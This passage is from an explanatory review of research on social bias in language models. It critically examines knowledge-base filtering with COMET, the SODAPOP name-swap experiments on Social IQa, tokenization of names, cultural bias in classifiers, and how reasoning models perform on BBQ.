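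Origin accounts for most of the overall loss of quality because nearly half of the terms are in that category. Its triples were the least valid even before filtering, probably because it is hard to make a sensible statement about what a country such as Norway causes.

The religion figures are the least certain. They are consistent with 36 triples and 108 ratings per model; if so, the improvement in neutrality is nine ratings. The filtered model treated religion terms less equally by sentiment, with the variance between terms rising from 69 to 104, but more equally by regard, with the variance falling from 108 to 97. With only 12 terms, a large change in one or two could have caused either result.

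VADER was also a poor measure of whether the filter had worked. Its labels matched human labels on 54.7% of the filtered model's triples, while labeling every triple "neutral" would have matched on 60.5%.

A narrower filter can reduce performance less. Speer reported on the ConceptNet blog that removing offensive dictionary definitions from release 5.8 did not significantly change its benchmark results. The filter for COMET was broader and removed praise and accurate negative statements along with the insults.

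Changing the data may work better for models that learn only from a knowledge base. *Are Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Biased* (2021) studied models that represent knowledge base entries as lists of numbers, usually without pretraining on text. It traced the models' bias to the data and reduced that bias by adding facts about underrepresented groups.

### Separating the two sources

Melotte and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and the knowledge base by building several versions of COMET. They combined three language models (GPT-2, T5-base and T5-small) with two knowledge bases, ConceptNet and Wikidata-CS, a collection of everyday facts from Wikidata. If bias changes when only the knowledge base changes, the knowledge base must be responsible, and the same reasoning applies to the language model.

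Melotte and colleagues found that both the language model and the knowledge base affect bias. The larger language models had more nuanced biases but were more biased than the smaller ones in certain categories, including statements about the usefulness of religions. Melotte and colleagues attribute this to the greater knowledge that large models acquire in pretraining. Bias also increased with the size of the knowledge base, according to Kraft and Soulier's summary of the study in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (2024). T5-small trained on ConceptNet described Afghans and Indians more negatively than average, and teachers and doctors more positively.

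With only two knowledge bases, however, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences. ConceptNet and Wikidata-CS also differ in their sources and in how they organize facts, and either could affect bias. The language models are hard to compare for a similar reason, because GPT-2 differs from the two T5 models in design and pretraining text as well as size. T5-small and T5-base are the best pair for isolating the effect of size. All three models were pretrained, so the study can't show how much bias would remain without pretraining. Like the filtering experiment, the study relied largely on sentiment and regard.

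### Does adding knowledge make a model neutral?

Developers often connect a language model to a knowledge base to make the model more accurate. Kraft and Soulier argue that these developers tend to assume the knowledge is neutral and to treat bias as a problem only in models that learn from raw text. For instance, the developers who made one training corpus from Wikidata wrote that human editors and filters remove inappropriate content from such knowledge bases.

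Kraft and Soulier base their objection on feminist philosophy of knowledge, which holds that what people know, and whether others believe them, depends partly on their position in society. A knowledge base therefore reflects the people who write it. In a 2023 survey, only 13% of active editors at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia and Wikidata, were women. Calling the editors' work "knowledge" gives their views an authority they may not deserve and makes the gaps harder to notice.

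They tested the claim on RoBERTa and on KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of RoBERTa with added knowledge from Wikidata. They used three measures of stereotypes and also had the models fill in facts about real people, such as "Dante was born in ___."

| Measure | Ideal | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT: strength of stereotyped associations | 0 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs: how often the model prefers the stereotype | 50% | 58.7% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
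| StereoSet: combined score for fairness and language ability | 100 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Correct facts about women | | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Correct facts about men | | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |

Adding Wikidata left the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores almost unchanged, and all three models still contained more knowledge about men than about women. The SEAT results were mixed. CoLAKE had much weaker gender associations than RoBERTa (0.33 compared with 0.94), while KEPLER had much stronger religious ones (0.89 compared with 0.13).

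These results show that a knowledge base doesn't reliably remove bias, but they don't show that it generally adds any. Kraft and Soulier call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that they tested only a few models, none recent. The results also may not apply to ConceptNet, because Wikidata consists mostly of encyclopedic facts.

Their proposed remedies include more knowledge base contributors from marginalized groups, criticism from outsiders, and records of where the knowledge came from. They also suggest exploring systems that can store more than one view of the truth. They cite the philosopher Alison Adam, who criticized Cyc, an early commonsense knowledge base, because it couldn't represent contradictory views.

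## What a Social IQa model associates with names

A model trained on Social IQa may answer a question about a person differently when only the person's first name changes. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong answers containing the word "violent" mislead such a model very slightly more often when the person's name is common among Black women than when it is common among white women. A later experiment suggests that this difference comes mainly from the model's pretraining rather than from Social IQa.

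### Millions of wrong answers

An and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Social IQa. The model answered 60.5% of the dataset's validation questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. They then tested it on new questions with automatically generated wrong answers.

One question begins "Harry opened their mouth to speak and what came out shocked everyone" and asks how you would describe Harry. BERT had to choose between the right answer, "a very aggressive and talkative person," and two wrong ones. A second model, RoBERTa, produced wrong answers by replacing up to three words of the right one, such as "a pretty smart and sensitive person" and "a very secretive and arrogant person."

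The researchers used 220 names in place of Harry. Fifty are common among Black Americans, 50 among white Americans, 60 among Asian Americans and 60 among Hispanic Americans, with about as many women's names as men's. With 50 situations, this made 19.2 million questions. A fair model should make mistakes equally often for every name.

Some of the "wrong" answers are arguably right. For example, when Tanisha turns her hobby of making wooden furniture into a career, "dedicated to her dreams" counts as right and "devoted towards artistic dreams" as wrong. The researchers rated 936 of the generated answers from 1 to 5 for plausibility as a correct answer. The average was 1.8, so most were clearly wrong.

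### How often a word misleads the model

For each name and word, An and colleagues calculated a success rate:

success rate = (wrong answers with the word that the model chose) / (all wrong answers with the word)

In a follow-up, An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, give an example for the name Nichelle. Of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent," 183 misled the model, a success rate of about 3.4%. (The paper says 3.28%, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

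To compare two groups of names, An and colleagues averaged the success rates in each group and calculated the relative difference:

relative difference = (a − b) / ((a + b) / 2)

Here a and b are the two averages. If they are 5.1% and 4.9%, the relative difference is 0.2 / 5, or 4%. These are the words with the largest relative differences between Black and white women's names:

| More misleading for Black women's names | Difference | p-value | More misleading for white women's names | Difference | p-value |
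|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| innocent | 6.0% | 0.00002 | sticking | 4.2% | 0.03 |
| cousin | 4.2% | 0.00003 | outgoing | 4.0% | 0.002 |
| dead | 4.2% | 0.005 | loud | 3.6% | 0.000006 |
| ally | 4.0% | below 0.000001 | funny | 3.5% | 0.0001 |
| violent | 3.9% | 0.00001 | cook | 3.2% | 0.29 |

An and colleagues point out that "dead" and "violent" are more negative than "outgoing" and "funny." But "innocent" tops the list for Black women, and "loud" is on the list for white women. Strangely, "pregnant" and "mother" misled the model more for white men's names than for white women's, while "college" and "leader" misled it more for the women's. An and colleagues had no explanation for this.

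The p-values come from a permutation test. For each word, the researchers pooled the 50 names and repeatedly divided them at random into two new groups of 25, recalculating the difference between the groups' success rates each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions that gave a larger difference than the real one. For "violent," it was about ten in a million.

The test measures how consistently the two groups differ, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean a large difference. If the success rate were 3.4% for every Black woman's name and 3.3% for every white woman's name, no random division of the names could give a larger difference, and the p-value would be zero. If Nichelle's success rate is typical, a relative difference of 3.9% is about 0.13 percentage points, or one extra mistake for roughly every 750 wrong answers containing "violent."

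Some of the p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because An and colleagues tested 443 words. Correcting for that many tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0001. The p-value for "violent" is well below that, but those for "outgoing" and "dead" are above it.

The differences were somewhat larger and easier to interpret when An and colleagues looked at a single situation. "Vicious" and "brutal" were about 7% more misleading for Black women's names, while "educated" was 7% more misleading and "caring" 6% more misleading for white women's names. However, in a situation like Harry's, "vicious" and "brutal" would be close to the right answer, "aggressive," so choosing them could be a fairly mild mistake.

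### Can the names be told apart?

Each name has 443 success rates, one for each word. An and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the names from two groups into two clusters by these rates, without using the group labels. The table shows how often the clusters matched the real groups, including results for three attempts to debias the model.

| Names compared | Original model | Race removed | Gender removed | Retrained on gender-swapped text |
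|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women and white men | 98% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Black women and Black men | 58% | 86% | 90% | 62% |
| Hispanic women and Hispanic men | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Asian women and Asian men | 52% | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| White women and Black women | 90% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| White men and Black men | 84% | 84% | 84% | 88% |

The 98% for white women and men means that the program put 49 of the 50 names in the right cluster. An and colleagues treat 50% as the score for a fair model, but none of their results is below 50%, which suggests that they matched clusters to groups in whichever way gave the higher score. If so, sorting 50 names at random would score about 56% on average, so the 58% for Black women and men is close to chance.

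The clusters can be so clear because the small differences are consistent. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in one word hardly matters, but hundreds of such differences in the same direction can identify a group. The clusters do not show that the model's answers differ much in practice.

### Debiasing changed little

The columns with race or gender removed show results after applying INLP, a method that finds and removes the parts of a model's internal representations that reveal an attribute. Removing race did not change the separation between Black and white names or the five most misleading words for Black women's names. "Violent" became slightly more misleading, with its relative difference rising from 3.9% to 4.1%. An and colleagues nevertheless say that the method reduced racial bias to some extent.

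Removing race also raised the separation between Black women and Black men from 58% to 86%. This may reflect a gender bias that was already there rather than a new one, because the program divides names by whatever difference is largest. In the original model, the largest difference could have been unrelated to gender, such as how common the names are. If INLP weakened that difference, gender could have become the largest one without growing.

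SentenceDebias, another method that edits a trained model, didn't change the result of any of the 16 comparisons An and colleagues made. Retraining BERT on text with gender words swapped reduced the separation between white women and men to 88%, but increased the separation between white and Hispanic men from 64% to 82%.

### Do the associations match people's stereotypes?

An and colleagues compared the model's associations with surveys by Cao and colleagues, who had asked people how American society sees various groups on 16 scales, such as cold to warm. Three of the SODAPOP researchers matched the misleading words to these scales without knowing which group each word came from, and found words for 15 of them.

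The model's ranking of Black and white women matched white participants' answers on 12 of the 15 scales and Black participants' answers on nine. Its ranking of white women and men matched both male and female participants' answers on ten. Tossing a coin for each scale would produce at least 12 matches about 2% of the time, at least ten about 15% and at least nine about 30%.

Only the match with white participants is therefore much better than chance, and even that is weaker evidence than it seems. The scales overlap, so a single word such as "cruel" can count toward warmth, likability and benevolence. The surveys also asked about race and gender separately, whereas the model ranked Black women against white women. This could be why the model ranked Black women as more powerful and dominant, while both groups of participants gave the opposite ranking.

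### Does the bias come from Social IQa?

SODAPOP tested a model trained on Social IQa, not the dataset itself. None of the 220 names occurs in the dataset's training questions, so the model can't have learned from them that people called Nichelle are violent. It could have learned associations with other names and applied them to similar ones, but BERT already distinguished between groups of names. A simple classifier using BERT's internal representations correctly guessed the gender of 86% of names it had not seen before.

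An and Rudinger tested whether the bias came from Social IQa or from pretraining. They replaced the names in the dataset's training questions with random ones, so that every group appeared equally often, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The model could then no longer learn from the dataset that people with certain names behave in certain ways. The groups of names remained about as easy to tell apart as before, so most of the bias must come from pretraining. The filtering experiment with COMET supported the same conclusion.

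RoBERTa may also have contributed to the results. It generated the wrong answers from questions that already contained a name, and An and colleagues apparently did not use the same wrong answers for every name in their main experiment, so RoBERTa's own associations could have affected which words appeared with which names. An and Rudinger avoided this problem by pooling the answers and using them for every name.

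Another possible cause is tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces called tokens. BERT keeps "Nancy" whole but splits many less common names into two or three tokens. White men's names are especially likely to stay whole, so comparing racial groups partly means comparing whole names with split ones.

To separate the effects of race and gender from those of tokenization, An and Rudinger sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens. Single-token names of Black women were still perfectly distinguishable from single-token names of white women, but names from the same racial and gender group were also distinguishable if they had different numbers of tokens. Names also clustered weakly by their frequency in the pretraining text. An and Rudinger didn't hold frequency constant, so it could explain some of the remaining difference between groups.

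Names seem to matter much less on Social IQa's original answers. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on Social IQa and swapped in the 200 most common and 200 least common names from US baby-name records. Neither a name's gender nor its frequency significantly affected accuracy, and the study did not test race. The models' answers were 1% to 2% less consistent for rare names than for common ones. Jeoung and colleagues suggest adding more varied names to the training set, where the most common tenth of US names accounts for 97% of all name mentions.

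### Names in newer models

Tokenization remains a problem for tests that swap names. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined the tokenizers of 12 language models. In their comparison, 64.8% of white men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names.

Nayeem and Rafiei also compared 200 pairs of names from the same racial and gender group, with similar frequency and length, where the tokenizer kept one name whole and split the other. Partway through processing, Qwen, Llama and Ministral models gave more weight to words that fitted the task when the name was whole, by an average of two to three percentage points. For a job applicant the words were favorable, but for a patient they included "worried" and "ill," so whole names did not always get better treatment. By the last step before the output,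 the gap had reversed for both job applicants and patients. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokenization alone causes the gaps, because they couldn't check how often each name appeared in the models' training text.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age, popularity and race. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, more typically white and less typically male, but this varied greatly with the sentence.

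### Cultural assumptions in other social datasets

Models can also learn assumptions about institutions such as religion and the family. In *Social Commonsense for Explanation and Cultural Bias Discovery*, Bauer, Tischer and Bansal (2023) looked for these assumptions in a dataset of tweets about hurricanes, labeled by emotion, and a dataset of interviews from Ugandan villages, labeled by what the speaker values.

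They matched each text to an everyday event in the knowledge base ATOMIC, such as "PersonX reads the bible." Then they removed the training texts for one event, retrained BERT, and measured its accuracy on the validation texts for that event. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen texts instead. The table shows some of the largest effects, with the number of validation texts calculated from the published percentages.

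| Event | Label | Validation texts | Accuracy, all training texts | Event removed | Random texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the weather forecast | love | 111 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| Sells something to the public | social significance | 34 | 88.2% | 67.7% | 88.2% |
| Provides something to children | basic human needs | 5 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Offers something to the gods | indigenous values | 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
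| Keeps someone in their prayers | disapproval | 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that religion strongly influences both classifiers, but only one answer changed in the two religious examples here. The weather result involves more texts, but its two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the classifier gave all 111 tweets one label before the removal and the opposite label after it. The result for selling is the most convincing, with seven more errors in 34 texts.

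Even a reliable effect might not be a bias. Bauer and colleagues count any positive or negative attitude toward an institution as cultural bias, and treat every label in the Ugandan dataset as positive. Religion is part of that dataset's definition of indigenous values, so a classifier that links offerings to the gods with this label is working correctly. They see a risk in reusing such a classifier elsewhere. Prayer often accompanies distress in the hurricane tweets, but it may be an ordinary part of life in another dataset.

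### Do reasoning models still rely on stereotypes?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which could help them avoid stereotyped guesses or lead them to justify those guesses. Researchers have tested this with BBQ, which includes ambiguous questions that a model should answer with "unknown" or "not enough info." *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a Muslim and a Mormon both flee before a bomb explodes, and the question is who planted it. A small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 first wrote that the text didn't identify the bomber, then brought up extremist groups and chose the Muslim.

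Wu and colleagues compared two such models with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, did the same later and got the opposite result for accuracy on ambiguous questions:

| Models | Wu: chat model | Wu: reasoning model | Luo: chat model | Luo: reasoning model |
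|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 82% | 90% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 93% | 95% | 98.7% | 91.7% |

The prompts may explain the disagreement. Luo and colleagues asked both kinds of model to reason step by step, while Wu and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each reasoning model. In both studies, the reasoning models did better when the text contained the answer.

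Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias. But their bias score for ambiguous questions counts only answers that pick one of the two people, and these became rarer with reasoning. For Llama, they fell from about 18% of ambiguous questions to 10% while the score hardly changed, so the number of stereotyped answers must have fallen too. Luo and colleagues' score covers all ambiguous questions. It is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it, and it was higher for the reasoning models than for their non-reasoning counterparts (7.9 points versus 7.1 for Llama, and 5.2 versus 1.0 for Qwen).

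When Luo and colleagues made two reasoning models answer immediately, without reasoning, average accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points and bias increased. They then had people examine 300 examples of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 85% of these, the model had repeated a stereotype as its main justification, and in 74% it had added information that wasn't in the question. Asking a model to check its reasoning for these two faults reduced bias without lowering accuracy.

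*BiasTrace* (2026) counts a BBQ answer as biased only if it is both wrong and in line with the stereotype, because a model can also err by answering "unknown" when the text contains the answer.

The models in these comparisons are small and old. SODAPOP changes only a name and can detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point, so a test like it might still find bias in a newer model with a nearly perfect BBQ score.
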